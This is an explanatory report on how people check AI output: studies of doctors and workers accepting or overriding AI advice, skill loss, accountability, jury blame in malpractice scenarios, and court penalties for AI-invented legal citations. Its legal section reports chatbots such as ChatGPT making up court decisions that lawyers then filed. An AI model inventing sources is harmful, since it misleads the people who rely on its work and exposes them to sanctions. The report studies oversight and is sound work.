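One possible safeguard is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) had 38 intensive care doctors do this in a simulated ward, with a mannequin as the patient and a researcher as the nurse. Under no time pressure, the doctors chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for each of six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They then saw a recommendation that they believed came from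 an AI, and said whether they would stop a machine that was about to give that dose automatically.

The doctors stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations, but also 29 per cent of the safe ones. The unsafe recommendations were extreme overdoses or underdoses, so more doctors might have missed a subtler error. No comparison group saw the recommendation first, so the study cannot show how much the order helped.

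A third of the recommendations were unsafe, far more than a hospital would accept from a real system. If only one in 100 were unsafe and the doctors stopped recommendations at the same rates, they would stop about 35 safe ones for every unsafe one. If the tool were better than the doctors, stopping so many safe recommendations would remove much of its benefit. It would not necessarily harm patients, because the doctor's own dose might be just as good and nobody knows the ideal dose for each patient with sepsis.

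Festor and colleagues also tracked the eye movements of 19 of the doctors. They looked at unsafe recommendations 37 per cent more often than at safe ones, but they did not look more at the patient's chart or monitor, where they might have found out what was wrong. They seem to have judged the advice mainly against what they already had in mind. That is enough to catch an extreme dose, but it may not catch an error that shows up only when the advice is checked against the patient's records.

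### Too little time to check

In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, about half of the 485 participants had a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle. They followed the chatbot's wrong answers no more often than participants without the limit (72 per cent of those they saw, compared with 75 per cent), but they followed its right answers less often (67 per cent, compared with 80 per cent). Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that the limit changed how well people distinguished right advice from wrong.

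The time limit did make it harder to replace a wrong answer with a right one. Shaw and Nave pooled their experiments and looked at cases in which someone consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. Under time pressure, people rejected its answer and solved the puzzle themselves in only 6 per cent of these cases, about 12 percentage points fewer than without the limit. In another 14 per cent, they rejected its answer but still got the puzzle wrong. A hurried worker may therefore suspect an error but be unable to correct it.

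On longer tasks, time pressure also leads people to hand over more of the work. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, asked 40 experienced freelance developers to build small web applications with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. The researchers used screen and keystroke recordings to estimate the steps each developer would have needed without AI and the share of those steps that the tools saved. The tools saved an average of 45 per cent of the steps for developers with one hour and 31 per cent for those with four. Developers with less time also copied more of the AI's output directly and had fewer exchanges with it.

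These figures depend on a simulation of how an average developer would have worked without AI. Padmakumar and colleagues also asked each developer ten questions about how the finished program worked, and those who had handed more of the work to AI generally understood the program less well. But some developers who relied heavily on the tools used them to learn about unfamiliar parts of the task, and they understood their programs well. When workers must later answer for a program, what they learn from the tool may matter more than how much they use it.

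### Skills that fade without practice

Bainbridge's essay is the classic source for the argument that automation weakens the skills needed to supervise it. An operator in an automated plant has to watch the system, recognise when it fails and perhaps take over. Taking over requires manual skill, and finding the fault requires knowledge of the process. Experienced operators move the process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while inexperienced operators overshoot and swing back and forth around it.

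Physical skills deteriorate when people don't use them, so a once-experienced operator who has spent years monitoring an automated system may be inexperienced by the time it fails. The task is also harder than it used to be, because the operator takes over when something unusual has gone wrong. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may require the most investment in training.

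There are signs of the same problem with AI. Shaw and Nave cite 2025 research reporting that repeatedly deferring to AI can make doctors worse at diagnosing without it. The research was on endoscopy, in which doctors examine the inside of the body with a camera.

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, found that some of its own staff were worried about this (Anthropic, 2025). In August 2025 it surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. On average they used Claude in about 60 per cent of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0 to 20 per cent of it. They preferred to delegate tasks that took little effort to check. One engineer praised Claude for work where "validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort".

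Anthropic describes a "paradox of supervision" in which using Claude well requires supervising it, and supervising it requires the coding skills that may fade with too much use. One employee worried more about losing the ability to use AI safely than about losing the ability to work without it. Some engineers deliberately did tasks by hand to stay in practice. Others were relaxed, and one thought lost skills would come back if needed.

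The study recorded opinions and did not test anyone's skills. The staff also knew their answers were not anonymous, and they work for the company that sells the product. The figures on delegation date from when Claude Opus 4 was among the strongest models available, so they may be a poor guide to how much people could delegate now.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) looked at what a user's knowledge still contributes when working with Claude Code, a tool that writes and runs software with some independence. It covered about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. An AI model read each transcript, rated the user's expertise at that task, and judged whether the user had reached the goal. Anthropic counted a session as a *verified success* only if there was hard evidence that the user had reached the goal, such as a passed test.

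| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after the session hit trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Abandoned after the session hit trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

These figures account for the type and value of the task, among other things. Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject helped almost as much as mastery.

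Expertise here meant knowledge of the problem, not necessarily of programming. An accountant who has never programmed counts as an expert if they know exactly which rules a script must enforce and spot the case it gets wrong. People in software occupations reached verified success in 30 per cent of sessions, compared with 26 per cent for people in other occupations.

This makes the paradox of supervision less severe, because someone can lose practice at writing code and still know what the code should do. But it does not remove the problem. An accountant learns how the accounts should look partly by preparing them, and the study cannot show whether that knowledge lasts once an AI prepares them instead. The study is also better evidence about finishing tasks than about catching hidden errors, since a session could count as a success even if the program passed its tests with a mistake that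 neither the user nor Claude noticed. The measures also overlap, because correcting Claude was counted as a sign of expertise.

### What money and feedback change

If people check too little because they have little to gain, paying them for accuracy should help. Shaw and Nave's third experiment tested this with 450 people online. One group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned at once whether each answer was right. The other group got neither payments nor feedback.

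The first group overrode 42 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 per cent in the second. It also followed slightly more of the right answers, 92 per cent compared with 88 per cent. Over-reliance fell a lot and under-reliance a little, so people had become better at telling good advice from bad. Even so, they solved only 46 per cent of the puzzles the chatbot got wrong, compared with 64 per cent without it.

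Shaw and Nave introduced the money and the feedback together, so their results cannot show which had the larger effect. Marcoccia and colleagues tested money without feedback. In their fourth experiment, some people gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, while "I don't know" cost nothing. A reminder appeared before every question. Among people with access to the AI, the stakes raised the share of questions they declined from 2 to 8 per cent, and the share of correct answers from 11 to 16 per cent. These participants with money at stake still lost about 6 cents per question on average, so they would have done better to decline every question.

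The stakes also led people to consult the AI less, on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. This was a good decision here because the AI was nearly always wrong. But people had to decide whether to ask before they saw the answer, and with a better tool the same caution could have made them miss good advice.

Money may thus make people warier of AI in general, while feedback helps them learn when to be wary. The two sets of experiments used different tasks, so this comparison is only suggestive. Few workers get feedback as fast as Shaw and Nave's participants did.

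### Having to explain a decision to someone

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested how accountability affected students doing a simulated flight task. An automated aid alerted the students to events, but it sometimes missed one or gave a wrong instruction, and the students could catch these errors by checking other instruments. The researchers held each student accountable for overall performance, accurate decisions, speed, a separate tracking task, or nothing.

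Students who were accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors, but accountability for speed or tracking did not have this effect. People apparently took more care over whatever they expected to explain. An employer who asks staff only how many cases they have closed may therefore get speed without better checking. Skitka and colleagues traced omission errors to lapses in vigilance, and commission errors to people failing to consider other information and believing that the aid had better judgement.

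The result was less clear with professionals. *Automation Bias*, an earlier study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, put airline pilots through simulated flights and found that imposing accountability on them had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they already felt accountable for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors. Pilots know they answer for a flight, so a reminder from an experimenter may add little. Careful people may also both check more and feel more accountable, without one causing the other.

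Accountability may matter most when the aid is poor. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes an experiment in which 52 students identified targets in simulated combat, with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among students who were accountable for their performance.

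In their 1999 review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that only some kinds of accountability make people think more carefully. Accountability works best when people know, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to someone who is well informed, who wants accuracy, and whose views they don't know. If they know that person's views, they can simply agree. If they learn only after deciding that they are accountable, they tend to defend their decision.

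Lerner and Tetlock also distinguished *process accountability*, in which people answer for how they reached a decision, from *outcome accountability*, in which they answer for how it turned out. They found that process accountability was more likely to produce careful thinking. It has a further advantage for work with AI, because when errors are rare, it is hard to tell from outcomes how well people checked the work.

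Suppose again that a tool is wrong 1 per cent of the time and a check finds 60 per cent of its errors. Over 100 outputs, a worker who never checks has a 37 per cent chance of letting no errors through, while a worker who checks every output has a 33 per cent chance of letting at least one through. An employer who judged them by results would often blame the careful worker and praise the careless one. The employer could learn more by asking what each worker compared the output with, but only if somebody can tell a real check from a form filled in without reading the output.

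Accountability can also lead people to ignore good advice. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that accountability often brings more effort and better decisions, but that people sometimes make worse decisions when they try to anticipate what someone else wants. A worker whose manager distrusts AI could therefore override a correct output, and one whose manager likes AI could accept a wrong one.

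The best direct example is *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment on managerial decisions that did not involve AI. It found that accountability made people in creative roles give less weight to research. When the research had little bearing on the problem, accountable participants relied more on their own judgement, which was reasonable. Accountability also made participants more confident in their predictions, accurate or not. A doctor who feels sure after preparing to justify overriding an AI tool may still be wrong.

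These studies do not establish how accountability affects under-reliance on current AI systems. The recent experiments by Shaw and Nave and by Marcoccia and colleagues used rewards but did not require anyone to justify an answer to a manager or a patient. The experiments that imposed accountability mostly used older aids and simulated tasks. There is reasonable evidence that accountability for accuracy can reduce automation bias, but it is uncertain how many good outputs workers would reject as a result.

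### Calling the AI an employee

Some companies now give AI agents, which can carry out tasks on their own, a name and a place on the organisation chart. Wiles and colleagues studied whether this changes how managers check the work. They surveyed 1,261 managers, 23 per cent of whom said their employer listed AI agents on a chart. They then ran the document review described earlier and analysed 813 responses.

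All the managers in each field reviewed the same documents, but the researchers randomly varied who they said had drafted them. One group read that the drafts came from an AI tool, another that they came from "ALEX-3", an AI employee on the manager's team, and a third that they came from a human employee called Alex.

Across all the managers, the AI employee label had no significant effect on any of the main outcomes. The effects appeared among managers whose own companies already listed AI agents on a chart. In that subgroup, compared with the AI tool label:

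- A score combining how many errors managers caught with how many of their flags were correct fell by 7 percentage points, or 16 per cent. The share of errors caught also fell by 7 points, from 37 per cent.
- When managers divided 100 points of accountability among the people and systems involved, they gave themselves about 9 fewer and the AI about 8 more.
- The share who asked for someone else to review the documents rose by 22 points from 50 per cent.

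Wiles and colleagues suggest that managers treat a tool's output as their own work and an employee's output as someone else's. Managers may therefore feel less accountable for the work of an AI employee, but their responsibility stays the same because the AI cannot lose pay or be dismissed.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than that for the drop in checking. The subgroup probably contained fewer than 200 people, split among three labels. Its difference from the other managers was statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level for errors caught, but only at the looser 10 per cent level for accountability. Companies with AI on their charts also tended to be larger and keener on AI, although the researchers found that company size, industry and managers' use of AI did not explain the pattern.

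Public accounts of the study have often omitted that its effects were confined to a subgroup of managers. Three of the four researchers work at the BCG Henderson Institute, part of the Boston Consulting Group, which advises companies on AI. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, a summary of a Harvard Business Review article, reports that managers found 18 per cent fewer errors and that individual accountability fell by 9 points. It mentions the sample of more than 1,200 managers but not the subgroup. It also recommends that companies redesign their workflows, the kind of project consultancies sell. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, an article for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, makes clear that the overall differences were not significant.

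Some of the managers who requested a second review may have realised that they had checked badly and asked for help. An employer would want that if the second reviewer had time to do the job properly. The experiment paid managers for requesting a review if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and penalised them for requesting one if they had caught more. In the subgroup, the AI employee label made managers about 17 percentage points more likely to make the choice that matched their performance. Matthew Kropp, one of the BCG researchers, took a less favourable view of the requests, describing them as "passing the buck" in an interview for Rogelberg (2026), *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*.

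## How juries judge doctors who follow or override AI

In US malpractice trials, jurors with no medical training usually decide whether a doctor used an AI tool sensibly. Most claims settle before trial, but lawyers negotiate settlements partly by estimating what a jury would have decided. Juries therefore influence how much blame a doctor expects for following wrong advice and for overriding right advice, and the ratio between the two sets the override threshold described earlier.

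### What negligence means

A patient who sues for negligence has to prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care, that the doctor's conduct fell below the standard of care, and that this caused the injury. Disputes about AI mostly concern the standard of care. A doctor can be wrong without being negligent, because the test is only whether a reasonably competent doctor could have made the same decision in the same circumstances. For example, missing a tumour may not be a breach if a careful colleague might also have missed it.

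Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, explains how English courts use two cases to determine what a reasonable doctor would do. Under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice as proper. *Bolitho* (1997) made clear that this opinion must also have a logical basis, so a judge can reject a custom that new research or technology has made indefensible. If custom were the only test, all the legal risk would fall on doctors who tried something better rather than on those who stuck to an outdated method.

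American courts traditionally judged doctors by what doctors customarily do, though some states now ask what a "reasonable physician" would do. Each side hires its own medical experts, and the jury decides which to believe. German courts appoint an independent expert, whose opinion often settles the question.

### The prediction that doctors would avoid unusual advice

In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the legal scholar Nicholson Price, with Gerke and Cohen, worked through eight scenarios and set out an influential view of how these rules would apply to AI. According to Ridley, in *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, they concluded that a doctor would be liable only after departing from the standard of care and injuring the patient. A recommendation from an AI system would not excuse the departure.

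Doctors would then be legally safest using AI as a "confirmatory tool", accepting advice that matched standard care and ignoring the rest. But patients would lose much of the benefit, because a system that draws on more knowledge than the doctor has is most useful when it recommends something the doctor would not have chosen.

In a passage quoted by the trade publication HealthExec, Price and colleagues predicted that courts would accept reliance on AI as a defence for unusual treatment well before they held doctors liable for rejecting AI advice. The legal scholar Michael Froomkin and colleagues, whom Berz cites, went further in 2019 and predicted that malpractice law would eventually require doctors to use machines that diagnose better than people. Berz argues that better average performance is not enough, and that a duty to use or follow AI arises only if an institution has endorsed the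 tool and doctors have enough information about it to judge its output.

### Four models of how people assign blame

These predictions depend on what jurors think. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested this with a sample of US adults in March 2020 for *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). Each participant read one version of a story, adapted from Price and colleagues, about a woman with ovarian cancer. A hospital's AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or an unusual dose five times as large. The doctor either accepted the recommendation or rejected it and gave the other dose. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient.

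Tobia and colleagues compared four models of how people might assign blame:

| Model | Accepts standard advice | Rejects standard advice | Accepts unusual advice | Rejects unusual advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the AI | Less blame | More blame | Less blame | More blame |
| Follow standard care | Less blame | More blame | More blame | Less blame |
| Follow both | Least blame | Most blame | In between | In between |
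| Discretion | Same | Same | Same | Same |

"Follow standard care" is how Price and colleagues described current law.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with US adults in 2023 and extended it to German adults and German hospital doctors. They included the doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. Participants in both studies rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the decision, so a higher rating means less blame.

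| Participants | Accepts standard advice | Rejects standard advice | Accepts unusual advice | Rejects unusual advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,356 US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 |
| 1,202 US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| 1,358 German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
| 248 German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |

(Tacconelli and colleagues print the German doctors' rating for accepting unusual advice as 60.07. This is evidently a misprint for 6.07, which matches the differences they report between the groups.)

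In all four samples, people thought it more reasonable for a doctor to accept standard advice than to reject it. For unusual advice, US adults in 2020 rated acceptance slightly higher than rejection, and in the later samples the two ratings did not differ significantly. If people had cared only about standard care, they would have blamed a doctor more for accepting unusual advice than for rejecting it. Both teams concluded that "follow both" described the results best.

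Among US adults, following the AI raised the average rating by about 1.2 points in 2020 and 0.4 points in 2023, while giving the standard dose raised it by about 0.7 points in 2020 and 0.3 points in 2023. German adults gave slightly more weight to the standard dose (0.3 points) than to the AI (0.2).

The figures for the German doctors were 0.5 for following the AI and 0.2 for the standard dose, but the 0.2 was not statistically significant. "Follow the AI" therefore describes their ratings about as well as "follow both". It is also less certain that these doctors judged accepting unusual advice the same as rejecting it. The 2023 US data rule out an advantage of more than about 0.4 points for accepting it, but among the German doctors the advantage could have been as large as 0.7, about the same as their penalty for rejecting standard advice.

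Tacconelli and colleagues present the US results as evidence that the pattern has lasted. It kept the same shape but became weaker, with the penalty for rejecting standard advice falling from 1.90 points in 2020 to 0.71 in 2023. Attitudes to AI may have changed, but the two teams also recruited participants through different companies, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

### When a radiologist misses what the AI found

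Radiologists often have to decide only whether an abnormality is present, which is simpler than choosing between two doses. Missed diagnoses are also the main reason patients sue them. *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports that 71 per cent of malpractice claims in radiology involve a diagnostic error, compared with 28 per cent in other specialties.

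In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein and Grayson Baird of Brown University and their colleagues tested how AI affects blame for missed diagnoses. They asked 1,334 adults to act as jurors in one of two invented cases. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. The radiologist made the same error in every version of a case, and only the information about AI varied.

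Some participants also learned how often the AI made mistakes. If the AI had missed the abnormality too, the researchers gave its *false omission rate*, the share of scans marked clear that in fact contain an abnormality, as 1 per cent. If the AI had found it, they gave its *false discovery rate*, the share of flagged scans that contain no abnormality, as 50 per cent. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share of participants who sided against the radiologist:

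| What participants learned about the AI | Brain bleed (652 people) | Lung cancer (682 people) |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and 1% of its "clear" marks are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, and 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

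When a radiologist missed a bleed that an AI system had found, the share of participants siding against the radiologist was about 17 percentage points higher than when no AI was used. When the AI had also missed the bleed, the share did not differ significantly from the no-AI case. The radiologist's error was the same in all three cases.

Bernstein thinks people tend to assume that AI gets everything right. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, he says that people have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict AI once they know that it makes mistakes. This explanation fits the brain-bleed results well but the lung-cancer results less well. In the lung-cancer case, telling participants that half of the AI's flags were wrong lowered the share who sided against the radiologist by only 5.6 percentage points, which could easily be due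 to chance with about 136 people in each group.

The 1 per cent figure may have helped the radiologist for another reason. If a system that is nearly always right when it marks a scan clear missed the bleed too, the bleed was probably hard to see.

The 50 per cent figure could also make jurors too lenient on the radiologist. Suppose 5 in every 100 scans show a bleed and half the tool's flags are wrong. A flag still raises the chance of a bleed from 5 to 50 per cent, which is a strong reason to look again. Jurors who hear only that half the flags are wrong may conclude that the radiologist could safely ignore them. In a real trial, the patient's lawyer could explain this or bring up figures that make the tool look better.

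### Reading the scan twice

In the cost model earlier, a record of careful checking might protect a doctor even when the check finds nothing. Bernstein, Baird and colleagues tested a similar idea in a second study, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. They used the brain-bleed case again with 282 new participants. In this case, the AI correctly flagged the scan, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient received t-PA, a drug that dissolves blood clots and can make bleeding worse, and suffered permanent brain damage.

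In the preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, half of the participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. The others read that the radiologist had interpreted it first without AI and then again with the AI's result. When the radiologist had read the scan once, 106 of 142 participants (74.7 per cent) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9 per cent) when the radiologist had read it twice.

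The second figure is close to the 56.3 per cent of participants in the first study who sided against a radiologist working without AI. Reading the scan twice may therefore remove most of the extra blame for disagreeing with the AI, though the two figures come from separate groups.

The study does not show why two readings helped. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may see two readings as careful professional judgement and a single reading after the AI's result as passive deference. Deference is an odd explanation, since this radiologist had rejected the AI's result. Participants may have thought that a radiologist who looked twice had tried harder. The experiment also changed both the number of readings and whether the radiologist formed an opinion before seeing the AI's result. A version in which the radiologist read the scan twice with the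 AI's result on screen would have separated the two. A news report in the managed-care journal AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether two readings would help a radiologist when the AI has missed the abnormality too.

Two readings also take longer. In AJMC's interview *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein says each practice has to decide for itself how to weigh reading time against legal risk. Suppose that, in one scan out of every 10,000, a radiologist dismisses a correct flag and the patient sues. A practice that reads every scan twice then does 10,000 extra readings to improve its chances in one lawsuit. To be worthwhile, the extra readings would probably have to catch errors as well. Bernstein expects that some ways of combining AI with a radiologist's reading would do so, but the jury experiment did not test accuracy.

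### Whether blame pushes doctors to defer

Many of these researchers believe that fear of lawsuits encourages doctors to go along with AI. "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you," Baird said in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. In *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), Bernstein warned of more "defensive medicine", in which doctors order extra scans and examinations to protect themselves.

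The radiology results support this for only one kind of advice. Participants blamed a radiologist more for dismissing a correct AI flag, but did not blame one significantly less for missing an abnormality that the AI had also missed. A radiologist who wanted to avoid blame would follow up everything the AI flagged, but would gain little by trusting a "clear" mark over their own suspicion. This pattern of blame would probably lead to more false alarms and unnecessary scans, but would not encourage radiologists to accept wrong "clear" marks, the form of over-reliance that leaves a tumour untreated.

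The chemotherapy experiments suggest a broader pressure on doctors to defer to AI, because participants judged doctors who followed the AI less harshly even though its advice had harmed the patient. But in those stories the AI was wrong whenever the doctor accepted its advice and right whenever the doctor rejected it. Participants may have blamed the doctors who rejected the advice for overriding the AI, or for having the right answer and not using it. To separate these explanations, researchers would need a case in which the doctor rejects wrong advice and then makes a different mistake.

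Another missing case is a radiologist who reads a scan correctly, then changes the report to match a wrong AI result. Bernstein says his team's work has shown that this happens. Jurors might be harsher on that radiologist than on one who missed the abnormality from the start.

All of these experiments also begin after a patient has come to harm, while a doctor deciding what to do must consider how likely harm is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that following a recommendation would harm 10 per cent of patients and overriding it would harm 5 per cent, and that every harmed patient sues, winning half the time if the doctor followed the AI and 73 per cent of the time if the doctor overrode it. The doctor would lose suits from 5 per cent of patients by following the advice and from about 3.7 per cent by overriding it. Overriding would then be safer for both doctor and patient, even though juries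 judge it more harshly. Tobia and colleagues also say that a doctor who is confident enough that the advice is harmful should reject it.

Written scenarios are a rough guide to verdicts for other reasons too. Participants neither heard experts argue nor discussed the case with other jurors. Tacconelli and colleagues excluded almost half of their US participants for failing attention checks or not finishing. Results also depend on how researchers ask the question. In 2023, US adults on average rated every version of the chemotherapy decision as more reasonable than not, while more than half of the participants in the brain-bleed case sided against a radiologist who had used no AI.

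A trial could also magnify AI's effect on individual jurors' votes. If 12 jurors voted independently at the rates in the first brain-bleed experiment, the chance that most would initially vote against the radiologist would be 56 per cent without AI and 92 per cent if the radiologist had dismissed a correct AI flag. Discussion might then strengthen or weaken that majority.

There is less evidence about doctors themselves. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey of 65 radiologists, found that only two trusted their AI tool when it conflicted with their first impression, while 33 trusted it when it agreed with them. This resembles the confirmatory use Price and colleagues predicted, but false alarms may explain it better than fear of liability does. Only 12 of the 65 thought false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable.

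A radiologist who distrusts an AI flag may still order another scan because of it, especially if the flag will be available to a patient's lawyer. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some hospitals permanently store AI findings with the images. Doctors interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* were also wary of the legal risk when their assessment of a psychiatric patient differed from an AI recommendation. These accounts make it plausible that doctors feel pressure to defer to AI, but they do not show how often that pressure changes what doctors do.

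### What courts have decided so far

Court records provide little evidence of how juries judge doctors who follow or override AI. In *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, Mello and Guha (2024) reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries involving AI or other software, some of them outside medicine. The medical cases included suits over faulty drug-management software, malfunctioning devices, and doctors' use of software to make decisions about care.

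The best-known case about a doctor's use of software is *Sampson v. HeartWise*. Joshua Sampson, aged 29, went to an Alabama clinic in 2015 because his father had died of a congenital heart defect. The clinic sent his test measurements to HeartWise, a company whose software labeled each result "normal" or "abnormal". HeartWise's report marked his heart ultrasound as normal, and his mother testified that a nurse practitioner told him he was healthy. He died less than three weeks later of a different congenital heart condition. One of the clinic's doctors testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound images before his death.

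Sampson's widow sued the clinic, two of its doctors and HeartWise. The trial court ruled for all the defendants without a trial. In 2023 the Alabama Supreme Court revived the negligence claims against the clinic and the doctors in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, but only because nobody had properly presented those claims to the lower court. The judges did not decide whether the doctors should have questioned the report.

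The court upheld the negligence ruling in HeartWise's favour. Mello and Guha attribute this partly to HeartWise's licensing agreement, which left final medical decisions to the doctors. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, says the developer "wasn't held liable", but the court also allowed a fraud claim to continue over how HeartWise described its programme.

The software in *Sampson* applied fixed screening rules and was far simpler than current AI. But Mello and Guha found that courts do not appear to distinguish AI from ordinary software, so the case may still influence later ones. They also found that patients who sue a doctor for following a wrong output have difficulty proving that the doctor should have known the tool was unreliable for them, because a tool may work well for some groups of patients and badly for others.

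There is even less case law on the other complaint, that a doctor wrongly ignored or failed to use a tool. Berz cites a 1999 English case, *Marriott v West Midlands*, as an example of a court willing to examine a failure to use available diagnostic technology. The case predates modern AI, and the court based its decision on a small risk of very serious harm that made it illogical not to refer the patient. In November 2026 Bettelheim reported that there were still few precedents for how AI might change malpractice liability in a field such as radiology. Precedents may be slow to appear because most malpractice cases settle privately and the rest can take years.

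## Rules that make the person who signs responsible

Courts have written hundreds of decisions about lawyers who use AI, but have said little so far about doctors who do. Courts hold lawyers to a rule that most professions share: whoever signs the work answers for it, whatever tool produced it. In US federal courts, this duty comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it. The rule is much older than AI and applies equally whether a junior colleague or a chatbot helped write the brief.

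A client who loses a case because of a false citation needs one person to hold to account, and should not have to work out whether the lawyer, an assistant or a software company made the mistake. The software itself cannot be held to account, because it cannot pay a fine or lose a licence.

The rule also gives the signer a reason to check. In the first example of the cost model above, a check cost the worker 2 and spared 3 in blame. If the worker could pass half the blame to the software company, the check would spare only 1.5, so it would no longer be worth doing.

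Judges outside the US have taken the same position. In The Jerusalem Post's *The employee relied on AI and made a mistake*, the lawyer Noa Rubin describes a petition to Israel's Supreme Court that contained dozens of non-existent citations and rulings. Justice Gila Canfy-Steinitz responded that professionals must verify the sources they use, even if an AI made them up.

### Lawyers who cited invented cases

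The best-known early example is *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline in a New York federal court. One of the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research, and a colleague signed the resulting brief without checking it. ChatGPT had made up several of the court decisions the brief cited. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes his remark that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'", which uses a phrase from Rule 11. Castel was punishing more than a failure to check. According to Vaquill, a company that sells US legal data, he found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, partly because they had made misleading statements to the court.

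Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It also includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in December 2025. It had reached 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

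Most of these decisions do not involve lawyers. Of the 1,492 US entries Vaquill found in the database in October 2026, 885 concerned people representing themselves and 587 involved a lawyer. The lawyers' entries rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. The UK has far fewer. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, by the barrister Lee (2026), listed 100 confirmed or suspected cases by late October.

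The numbers may now be falling. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth, a pace that would give about 200 for the full quarter. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools. However, Charlotin also keeps finding older decisions and adding them to the database. If the quarterly figures cover the whole database, 944 of its cases date from before 2026, about 230 more than it contained at the end of 2025. The counts for the latest quarters will probably rise in the same way.

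Penalties are usually modest. Vaquill found that 158 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers recorded a payment of more than $1, with a median of $3,000. These payments include opponents' legal fees as well as fines. A professional sanction was recorded in 116 entries, including some of those with payments. Many of the rest are warnings or orders to explain what happened.

The heavier penalties often went to those who responded poorly when the error was discovered. The table shows five cases. The first four come from Vaquill's summaries and the last from *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026).

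| Case | How the lawyers responded to the error | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| *People v. Crabill*, Colorado, 2023 | Found the problem before a hearing, did not tell the court, then falsely blamed an intern | Suspension for a year and a day, with 90 days served and the rest on probation |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, Oregon, 2025–26 | Deleted the invented cases but kept the statements of law they had supported | $110,204, the largest sum in the US lawyer entries |
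| *Fletcher v. Experian*, Fifth Circuit, 2026 | Did not fully accept responsibility or explain openly | $2,500 |
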